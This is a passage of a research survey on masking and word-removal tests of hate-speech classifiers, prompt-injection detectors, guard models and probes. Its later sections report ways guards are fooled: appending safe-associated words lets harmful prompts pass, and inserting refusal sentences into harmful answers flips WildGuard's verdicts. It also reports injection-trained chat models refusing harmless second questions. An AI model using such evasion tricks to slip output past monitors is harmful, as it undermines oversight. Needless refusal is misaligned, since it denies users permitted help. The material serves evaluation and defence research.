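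### Tests that mask almost nothing

An unchanged verdict is uninformative if the texts don't contain the words chosen for masking, however carefully they were chosen. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained a classifier to assign French news articles to sections such as politics and sport, then tested whether it was recognising the publisher instead of the subject. Topic words were the legitimate evidence for this task. Sobhy masked reporters' bylines, section headers and publishers' web domains in 199 articles, using fixed rules and lists instead of attention. The F1 score was 0.819 both before and after masking, and it did not change for any section.

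But the rules matched only four tokens in all 199 articles, or 0.004 per cent of the text. At least 195 articles went back into the classifier unchanged, so their predictions had to stay the same. Sobhy acknowledges that this limits the weight of the result and offers other evidence. For instance, retraining with far fewer articles from *Le Monde*, the largest source, left the F1 score on publishers outside the training data almost the same (0.802 against 0.799).

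Four texts provide little evidence about whether a classifier relies on the masked words. If masking flips the verdict in a share $f$ of the texts that contain a masked word, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ such texts is $(1-f)^n$, assuming the texts are independent. With $f = 0.3$ and $n = 4$, this chance is 24 per cent, so a classifier that depends on the masked words in nearly a third of cases could easily appear not to use them. With 100 affected texts, even a flip rate of 3 per cent would go unseen only about 5 per cent of the time. Because this chance depends on how many texts the masks changed, a moderation study should report that number next to the total.

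### Conclusions that each outcome permits

The table below applies to texts that the classifier originally flagged, provided that people have labelled the masked words as topic words and that an empty text gets a low harm score. For a changed verdict, masking random words must also lower the score much less than masking the topic words does.

| With topic words masked | Topic words alone | Harmless text with the same topic words | Permitted conclusion |
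|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Harmful | Classifier flags it | The topic words are enough for a harmful verdict and cause false alarms. |
| Verdict changes | Harmful | Classifier passes it | The topic words are enough alone, but this harmless context outweighs them. Other contexts may not. |
| Verdict changes | Acceptable | Classifier flags it | The classifier needs the topic words plus something else, which the harmless text may share, such as the question form. |
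| Verdict changes | Acceptable | Classifier passes it | The classifier combines the topic words with others. If readers still find the masked text harmful, it gives the remaining words too little weight. |
| Verdict stays | Harmful | Either result | The topic words are enough, and so is something in the remaining text. Masking in groups may show what it is. |
| Verdict stays | Acceptable | Classifier flags it | Something other than these topic words alone causes the false alarm. |
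| Verdict stays | Acceptable | Classifier passes it | The remaining words are enough. They may express intent or be another shortcut. |
| Verdict stays, but log-odds fall much further than with random words masked | Any result | Any result | The classifier uses the topic words, and its score was too close to 1 for the verdict to change. |
| Masks match words in only a handful of texts | Any result | Any result | An unchanged average says almost nothing about reliance on these words. |

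## Masking tests on hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

Most word-removal studies of moderation classifiers concern the names of groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women". These words became the standard test because early classifiers flagged harmless sentences that contained them. Very few of the studies used attention to choose which words to remove. Most used hand-made lists or words that predicted the label in the training data.

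### Why classifiers flagged the names of groups

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The cause was its 127,820 training comments, in which "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In the test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, about 58 per cent of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so treating the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not.

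To measure the bias, Dixon and his co-authors picked 51 group names by hand and put them into sentence templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all …") and half harmless ("I am …"). They then expanded the training data with 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the names that were overrepresented in toxic comments. This raised the chance that a toxic template sentence scored above a harmless one from 95.2 to 96.0 per cent. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 94.6 per cent, so the choice of passages mattered, not just the extra data.

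The way researchers collect abusive posts can create the same kind of shortcut for whole subjects. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so researchers usually search for it. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) contrasts biased sampling, which gathers posts through chosen search terms, with boosted random sampling, which starts from random posts and adds offensive ones. If the search terms come from a few subjects, words about those subjects will predict abuse in the dataset, and a classifier can do well on test posts from the same collection by recognising the subject.

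Wiegand and others showed in 2019 that abusive-language classifiers often fail on datasets they were not trained on. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey, reports their finding that models trained on mostly explicit abuse with less biased sampling did well on similar datasets. Datasets that combined biased sampling with implicit abuse contained features that usually did not carry over to other datasets.

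### Removing group names from a classifier

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested what happens when a classifier has no access to group names. They used 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, with 2,027 of the posts labelled as hate. They first trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a post but not their order. From the words it weighted most heavily, they used their own judgement to pick 25 group identifiers, including "muslim", "jew", "gay", "women", "white" and "religion". They did not use attention to select these words.

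They then removed random sets of these words, from none to all 25, and measured the F1 score on Gab test posts and accuracy on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers. They assumed these articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flag as a false alarm.

Removing more words reduced the false alarms but also made the classifier worse at finding hate speech. Removing all 25 words from the training and test texts raised accuracy on the articles from 75.6 to 89.7 per cent but lowered F1 on Gab from 59.6 to 53.4. The group names had caused false alarms but had also helped the classifier recognise real hate speech. As with ROAR, these figures describe retrained classifiers, not the original one.

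BERT has no single weight per word to read off. Kennedy's group therefore used a masking score called Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $p$ is the word or phrase, and $x \setminus p$ is the post with padding tokens in place of $p$. The score $s$ is the classifier's output for "hate" minus its output for "non-hate" before the softmax, which for two labels is the log-odds of hate. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over different surroundings $x_\delta$, estimated from 20 samples in which a language model replaces the words around $p$. If masking "muslim" lowers the log-odds by 3, 2 and 1 in three different surroundings, its SOC score is 2. SOC therefore estimates a word's typical effect across contexts, whereas ordinary removal measures its effect in a single sentence.

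The 20 words with the highest average SOC scores included slurs, but also "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mosques" and "mexican". "Nitrous" and "niro" were also on the list, perhaps because they share pieces with a slur when BERT's tokenizer splits them. BERT flagged about 22 per cent of the newspaper articles. One false alarm was a sentence reporting that many Africans' greatest fear was ethnic hatred between black people. Kennedy and colleagues call such models "over-attentive" to group identifiers, but their evidence comes from masking, not attention weights.

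### Penalising the importance of group names

Kennedy's group wanted to reduce the false alarms without hiding the names, so they trained BERT with an additional penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

$\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual training loss, $S$ is the list of group identifiers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An identifier with a SOC score of 2 adds $4\alpha$ to the loss, and one with a score of 0 adds nothing. The classifier can still learn that "muslim" beside an insult is hateful, because SOC averages over other surroundings. A simpler version masks the word only in its actual sentence, so it also penalises combinations that a good classifier needs.

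In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments with the published code on an older graphics card. The table gives the average results, in per cent, for classifiers trained on Gab.

| Classifier | F1 on Gab, original | Accuracy on articles, original | F1 on Gab, reproduction | Accuracy on articles, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
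| Identifiers removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Simple masking penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as removing the words did, and gave an F1 score about three points higher than removing the words did. The weaker penalty had the best F1 score, but its lead of 1.6 points over ordinary BERT is smaller than the standard deviation between ordinary BERT's runs (3.1 points). After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the SOC ranking, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose.

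Purohit and colleagues found that recall (the share of hateful posts the classifier catches) was 66.2 per cent with the SOC penalty and 56.0 per cent with the words removed. The original study also found higher recall with the penalty. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless say they could not confirm that improvement, and their scores on Gab were lower than the original ones.

For classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, Kennedy's group found that the strong penalty raised accuracy on the articles from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent. The reproduction reports the Stormfront improvements as confirmed, yet its table shows lower accuracy with the penalty (90.9 per cent) than without it (91.9 per cent). The two studies give fair support to the claim that penalising group names reduces detection less than deleting them does. How much the penalty reduces false alarms is much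 less certain.

### Necessity and sufficiency of group names

Balkır and colleagues take their measures of necessity and sufficiency from causal inference. Let $f(x) = y$ be the verdict on a text whose word at position $i$ is $a$. Then

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

where $c$ is a variant of the text, $a'$ is a different word, and $y'$ is the other verdict. To find the necessity of "women" in a hateful sentence, one starts from flagged variants that contain the word, replaces it, and sees how often the flag disappears. To find its sufficiency, one starts from variants that lack the word and pass, inserts "women", and sees how often the classifier flags them. Unlike the removal and keep-only drops, these measures count changed verdicts across many variants.

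In practice, they estimate both numbers without checking every condition in the formulas. They replace random sets of words, which always include "women" for necessity and never include it for sufficiency. In the necessity estimate, a variant with $k$ replaced words has weight $1/k$, so variants with more replacements count for less. They generate about 100 variants per word for each measure.

A gap-filling version of GPT-2 supplies the new text, using one to seven tokens per gap. Balkır's group trained it only on 130,430 texts labelled neutral, because a model trained on all the data might write something hateful around "women". The classifier would rightly flag the result, and "women" would appear sufficient because of what the language model had added. The group also tried BERT for the replacements, but it repeatedly produced a few very common words. The neutral model's replacements are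 more varied. It can turn "I hate [group]" into "I hate surprises" or "I hate crying", but its sentences get worse as the number of gaps grows.

The test sentences come from HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases that Röttger and others published in 2021. Balkır's group chose the names "women" and "Muslims" in advance and measured their necessity and sufficiency in 120 explicitly hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting". They then looked for false alarms in two other sets of HateCheck cases. The first mentions the groups harmlessly ("I live with two …"), and the second expresses hostility towards targets that hate-speech rules don't protect, including professions, individuals and objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower").

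They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, once with "hate" labels and once with broader "abuse" labels. In the table, the first number in each pair is for women and the second for Muslims. The last column gives flags on unprotected groups, individuals and objects, in that order.

| Dataset and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged | Unprotected targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
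| Founta, hate | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 2% / 78% | 19% / 15% / 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 2% / 78% | 45% / 72% / 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 2% / 78% | 37% / 18% / 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 31% / 22% | 26% / 28% / 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 36% / 82% | 2% / 0% / 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.88 | 42% / 96% | 40% / 61% / 0% |

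Balkır and colleagues expected group names to be less necessary for classifiers trained on abuse labels than for those trained on hate-speech labels, because hate speech must target a group and abuse need not. This was true in five of the six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data.

High sufficiency was associated with false alarms on harmless mentions, as predicted. But similar sufficiency scores can come with quite different error rates. "Women" had a score of 0.71 and 36 per cent of its harmless mentions were flagged, while "Muslims" had a score of 0.74 and 78 per cent were flagged. These percentages are coarse because there were only 90 harmless sentences in all, and three of the classifiers had the same pair of percentages.

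Low necessity in an explicitly hateful sentence means that the classifier usually still flags the sentence when the group name is removed. Balkır's group reads this as a warning that the classifier relies too much on the hostile context and neglects the target, although in a masking test it might look like a good sign because the classifier did not depend on the topic word. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity overall, and it flagged 37 per cent of complaints about objects, such as a dislike of cauliflower, which are neither abuse nor hate speech. Many of its flags on sentences about individuals may be correct under its own labels, since "You make me sick" can be abuse without being hate speech.

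Using mask tokens instead of new text lowered the necessity of "women" for the Founta abuse classifier from 0.54 to 0.19. This makes sense because "I hate surprises" rules out a human target, while "I hate ▢" leaves one possible. Necessity was still lowest for this classifier and highest for the one trained on Vidgen's hate labels. A researcher could therefore use mask tokens to compare classifiers quickly, but values from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

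Two measures are also more informative here than a single average. SHAP, a widely used method that gives each word one score, produced similar importance scores for "Muslims" in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37). But their sufficiency scores differed much more (0.82 and 0.41), as did their false-alarm rates on harmless mentions of Muslims (78 and 22 per cent).

### Attention as an aid to a word list

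In *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020) of VK, Russia's largest social network, manually compiled a list of words related to targeted groups and examined a classifier's attention weights to find other words that might trigger it. The list had 214 words, including "woman", "Jew" and "gay", but also "cow" (an insult about someone's looks) and "admin".

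The model Zueva and her co-authors used had no encoder before its attention layer. Attention did best on models of this kind in Jain and Wallace's tests and in Serrano and Smith's, so the weights were probably more trustworthy than a transformer's would be. However, Zueva and her co-authors do not report how many words attention contributed, and they did not mask those words in the finished classifiers to check whether the words affected the verdict.

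One experiment masked listed words during training, replacing each with an "unknown" token half the time. On the study's own 100,000 comments, masking alone lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.65 and barely changed the study's measure of bias. Adding harmless text generated from the listed words raised F1 to 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the generated text without masking. Because the experiment masked the whole list, it can't show whether the words found through attention were better choices than the others.

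### Topic phrases added to harmless comments

Many moderation systems now use a general language model to judge content, and recent studies of these models tend to add or swap words instead of masking them. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether offensive words explain false alarms. Among harmless comments from news sites, GPT-4o flagged 49 per cent of those that contained an offensive word and 5.6 per cent of those that did not. Comments without offensive words still accounted for 70 per cent of the false alarms because they were much more common.

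To test the effect of topic, Wang's group put a phrase in front of 5,000 harmless comments, leaving the comments themselves unchanged. The neutral phrase was "In a discussion about something, someone commented". The other phrases named a subject and a speaker, such as politics and a politician. The group chose these phrases because an earlier part of the study had linked political themes to false positives more strongly than workplace themes. The first row below shows the false-positive rate with the neutral phrase, derived from their published figures, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

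| Subject and speaker | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace, a colleague | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Politics, a Republican | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

These changes are small in absolute terms, but some are large relative to the starting rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 49 of the 5,000 comments with the neutral phrase and about 107 when the speaker was a Republican.

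Topic only partly explains the results, although Wang and colleagues interpret them as an effect of topic. The Democrat and Republican phrases name the same topic, so the difference between them must come from the speaker. The politician and colleague phrases change both topic and speaker, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also covered only one sentence template and three models that are now old.

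### Swapping one group name for another

A masked sentence may no longer support its label. Swapping group names avoids this problem, because a sentence with "Muslims" in place of "women" is still complete and should normally get the same verdict.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models in September 2026 on 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful. Each template appeared with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. On HateCheck as a whole, every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95 per cent. Even so, changing only the group name changed the verdict on some hateful templates:

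| Model | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% |

A low figure here does not prove that a model detects intent. A classifier that flagged every group name would also score low because its output would never change, and only its errors on harmless templates would reveal the problem. These four models' balanced accuracy is too high for them to be classifying that crudely.

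To find out which groups the models treated differently, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group $g$:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, $G$ is the set of seven groups, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses the version about immigrants, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

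Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. This is the reverse of the error Dixon's group found, since here a group's name made the model less likely to flag a sentence. For example, Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. These verdicts are inconsistent even if "women like you" is aimed at one person, because "trans people like you" could be read the same way.

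The models output a reason with each verdict. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, the reasons showed this same contrast. These reasons may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, and Wang and Song treat them only as stated criteria.

Next they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The wording of a policy can therefore change how a model handles a group name, though not always as intended.

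GLM's false alarms were also uneven across groups, partly because the test sentences differed. It wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only templates that all seven groups shared, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. A study that compares error rates between groups without matching the sentences could easily mistake the effect of different sentences for a reaction to the group's name.

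All four models got the same 26 HateCheck cases wrong, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these cases, the models flagged abuse that was not aimed at a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". Like the BERT classifiers trained on abuse labels, they responded to hostility even when the sentence lacked the target that would make it hate speech. They made these errors even though HateCheck has been public since 2021 and they may have seen its sentences in training. The test covered only models from Chinese companies and used short English templates, which are much simpler than real posts.

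## Word-removal tests on guard models and prompt-attack detectors

The hate-speech studies mostly removed or swapped the names of groups. Guard-model researchers have worked more with words common in attacks or harmful requests. A full masking test would take a current guard model, mask the words it attends to most, and compare the change in its score with human labels of topic and intent. None of the studies below does all of this. One displays a guard's attention but masks nothing, and the studies that remove or add words select them by how well they predict the label rather than by attention.

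### Attention on "ignore"

Some guards check only for prompt injection, and many of these are small encoders. The word "ignore" is common both in the attacks they are trained on and in ordinary requests.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested the open detector ProtectAIv2 on the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The detector put very high attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. Their own detector, InjecGuard, spread its attention over the whole sentence and classified it as benign. They conclude that ProtectAIv2 relies on the word "ignore". This is plausible, but they show only one sentence and did not mask the word to check. InjecGuard's evenly spread attention is weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on the word, because a model can depend on words it barely attends to, as Pruthi's group showed.

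The rest of the study chooses words by frequency. To build a test set called NotInject, Li and Liu ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and scored each word $w$ by

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where $R_b$ is its rank among the harmless prompts, $R_m$ is its rank among the attacks, and rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word that ranks 2,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks scores 1,950. But a word that ranks 6,000th and 3,000th scores 3,000, although it is rare in both, so the raw score needs filtering. GPT-4o-mini removed words that it judged untypical of attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the 113 remaining trigger words, and people checked the sentences.

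The table gives the share of texts that each guard classified correctly.

| Guard | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

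Trigger words can't explain most of the false alarms from the first three guards, because those guards also flag about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAIv2 gives clearer evidence that trigger words cause false alarms, since its error rate rises from 14 to 43 per cent when the sentences contain them. Llama Guard 3 passes almost every NotInject sentence but also misses most of the attacks, so its high accuracy on NotInject isn't evidence that it recognises intent.

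To reduce InjecGuard's own false alarms, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, which is a keep-only test on single tokens. No token is an attack by itself, so any token the detector flags points to a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing flagged tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added. Accuracy rose from 64.3 to 87.3 per cent on NotInject and from 76.0 to 77.4 per cent on attacks. An existing method for reducing shortcuts did about as well on NotInject (86.7 per cent) but lowered accuracy on attacks to 65.5 per cent.

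InjecGuard's gain on NotInject probably overstates its improvement. The same language model wrote the new training texts and the test sentences from the same prompt, with one to three listed words in each, so InjecGuard may have learned to recognise that kind of sentence as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts rose much less, from 81.4 to 85.7 per cent.

The detector was also sensitive to small changes in its training data. Its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.2 to 64.3 per cent after an earlier step added 435 synthetic attacks, in formats such as emails and tables, to a training set of about 76,000 texts. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of the fall.

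### Trigger words inserted and removed

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used NotInject for a removal test in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. (Hao Li is also an author of the NotInject paper.) The paper also describes an insertion test that makes two altered copies of a harmless prompt. One copy has a trigger word such as "override" inserted where the grammar allows it. The other, the control, has a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. A guard that relies on trigger words should reject the first copy much more often than the original prompt, but reject the control only about as often as the original.

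Li and colleagues say that the control words did not raise rejections, but they give no figures to show this. Their published figures compare rejection rates on two sets of harmless prompts, nearly 4,000 ordinary ones and the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words each. The difference between the two rates therefore includes the effect of any other differences between the sets. They also describe the increase as the effect of a single trigger token, although each sentence has three. They say that the increase reaches 40 to 50 percentage points both for guards and for chat models trained to resist injection, but only two guards show an increase that large, and none of the chat models rejected more than 15.9 per cent of the NotInject sentences.

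For the removal test, they deleted the trigger words from the 113 sentences and ran the guards again. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how much of the gap between ordinary prompts and NotInject disappeared after the words were removed.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Flagged without trigger words | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
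| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 75% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 22% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | More than all |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 37% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 4% |

Masking words in a harmful text can also remove its harmful intent. The NotInject sentences avoid this problem because they are harmless with or without their trigger words, so a guard that tracked intent would pass both versions.

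Li and colleagues conclude that surface tokens, not intent, drive these rejections. The ProtectAIv2 result supports this well, since about 34 of the 113 verdicts changed, which fits the attention pattern on "ignore". For LakeraGuard, most of the gap remained, and for Deepset only one verdict changed. Perhaps these guards react to other words in the sentences, or to the style of GPT-4o-mini. Removing three words may also have made the sentences look suspicious and kept some rejections in place. Removing random words for comparison, or using scores instead of verdicts, would help separate these explanations, but the study did neither.

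The LakeraGuard figures also conflict with the earlier ones. In Li and Liu's test, LakeraGuard wrongly flagged about 42 of the 339 NotInject sentences. Even if all of them had three trigger words, that would be 37 per cent of the three-word group, well below the 58.5 per cent in the table. The product or its settings had probably changed between the two studies, a common problem in testing commercial guards. PromptGuard improved between versions. The first flagged 99 per cent of NotInject, and its successor flagged 11.5 per cent of the sentences with three trigger words.

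Some shortcuts don't depend on a particular word. Li and colleagues put two unrelated multiple-choice questions into one prompt and gave it to Mistral chat models, with and without training against prompt injection. They counted a refusal whenever a response contained no recognisable answer. The model without this training refused between 2 and 3 per cent of the questions in either position. The model trained with StruQ refused 2.4 per cent of the first questions and 62.2 per cent of the second. The model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1 per cent of the first and 89.6 per cent of the second.

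These models had apparently learned to treat text late in a prompt as suspicious, so masking words in the second question might well leave the refusal in place. The Llama 3 models showed a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret because their second question was in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to give such fields less authority than instructions.

### Question words as a sign of safety

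Tasawong and colleagues chose the words for their experiments by local mutual information, computed on the guards' training data. For WildGuard, an open guard model, the five entries most associated with safe prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The list for harmful prompts included "write", "generate", "create", "of", "the" and "to". A test that masked only slurs and words for weapons and drugs would miss all of these.

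Tasawong and colleagues first tested the guards on bags of words instead of sentences. Each bag held between 1 and 100 words drawn at random from the 100 most associated with harm. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these bags as the number of words grew, and more than when the words were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Tasawong and colleagues count every flag as an error because a bag of words expresses no intent. That label is debatable when the words hint at a harmful subject, but the comparison with random words shows that the choice of words affects how often the guards flag a bag.

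They then appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from the OR-Bench test set. NemoGuard missed 135 of the altered prompts and WildGuard missed 20. Judging by their recall on the original set, the guards would have missed about 40 and 5, respectively, without the added words. The relative increase was large for both, but WildGuard still caught 97 per cent of the prompts.

The third experiment tried to subtract the effect of keywords from WildGuard's output. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys most of the sentence's meaning and keeps the vocabulary, so the score of the shuffled text should approximate what the words contribute on their own. The corrected output is

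$$f_{\text{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } X)$$

where $f$ gives the scores before the softmax, $\lambda$ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are associated with the label, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a prompt scores 3 for "harmful" and 1 for "safe", its shuffled version scores 4 for "harmful", and $\alpha$ is 1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the corrected harmful score is 1.8 and the guard still flags the prompt. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the score is 0.6 and the guard passes it.

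The results are averages over six test sets, in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful.

| Correction to WildGuard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, α = 1.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Reducing the effect of harm-associated words made WildGuard's flags more reliable, but WildGuard also missed more harmful prompts. These words had caused both false alarms and correct detections, as group names had in Kennedy's hate speech experiments. Tasawong and colleagues acknowledge that the correction removes some reliance on shortcuts but doesn't add any understanding of intent.

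Like the correction, raising the threshold trades recall for precision, so the correction is useful only if it gives higher precision than a raised threshold with the same recall. Shuffling also leaves some of the meaning in place. Anyone who reads "neighbour caught kill without getting my" can guess what the question was about. The shuffled score therefore includes evidence that a guard should use, and subtracting that score penalises the guard for using it.

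### Lexical ablation on probes

Some monitors use a probe instead of a separate guard model. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's hidden states as input. Because these states contain much information about meaning, researchers have sometimes taken a successful probe as proof that the model represents malicious intent.

*The Illusion of Intent* tests whether probes detect malicious intent by removing words that strongly predicted the label. It reports AUROC, the share of malicious-harmless prompt pairs in which the malicious prompt scores higher. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Removing the words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper concludes that the probes had acted as keyword counters.

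The fall is evidence that the probes depended heavily on those words. The hidden states still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, however, since a probe with no information about the label would have an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine pairs out of ten, so reversing its sign would give an AUROC above 0.90.

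This might happen, for example, with a probe that only counts keywords, adding one point for each word on a list. Suppose every malicious prompt contains five listed words and every harmless prompt contains one, so the AUROC is 1. If the tester removes the listed words from the malicious prompts only, those prompts score 0 and the harmless ones still score 1, so the AUROC drops to 0. If the tester removes the words from both kinds, every prompt scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half.

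Removing words from only one class would therefore produce a reversal even if the probe had no other fault. A reversal after removal from both classes would be more surprising, because the probe must then be scoring some difference in the remaining text, such as length or style, in the wrong direction. Since the interpretation depends on which was done, a removal test on labelled texts should apply the same word list to both classes and report how the scores moved in each.

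*The Illusion of Intent* also tests probes on prompts that use the same words but differ in intent, which avoids the problem of one-sided removal. Standard probes had difficulty with these prompts too. Training on such pairs helped in a small pilot.

In controlled experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues also found, in *False Sense of Security*, that probes for malicious input had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction, which helps to explain why the probes did poorly on unfamiliar data. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful commands to robots, cautions that when AUROC falls, the information may have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't read. In the same study, a classifier that saw only which words occurred reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so a probe could score highly on those commands without detecting intent.

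### Masking parts of the model

Researchers can also mask parts of the guard model instead of words in the text. Masking an internal component, such as an attention head, disables part of the model's processing for every text but leaves the input intact. This can show which parts of the model produce a verdict, whereas masking input words can show which words the verdict depends on.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) masked components of guards that judge a chatbot's answers. They started from the training data. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 answers that refuse a harmful request are labeled "unharmful". A guard could therefore learn that a refusal phrase makes an answer safe, although an answer can contain one and still provide harmful material.

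To test this, they chose three refusal sentences based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuard's training data and inserted them into answers that people had labelled harmful, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. They inserted one sentence at a time because they thought the many keywords added in earlier tests could change a text's meaning. In 37.7 per cent of the harmful answers, at least one of the three sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences that contained no refusal did so in 0.7 per cent. Without any added sentences, WildGuard had labelled 67.4 per cent of the harmful answers as harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

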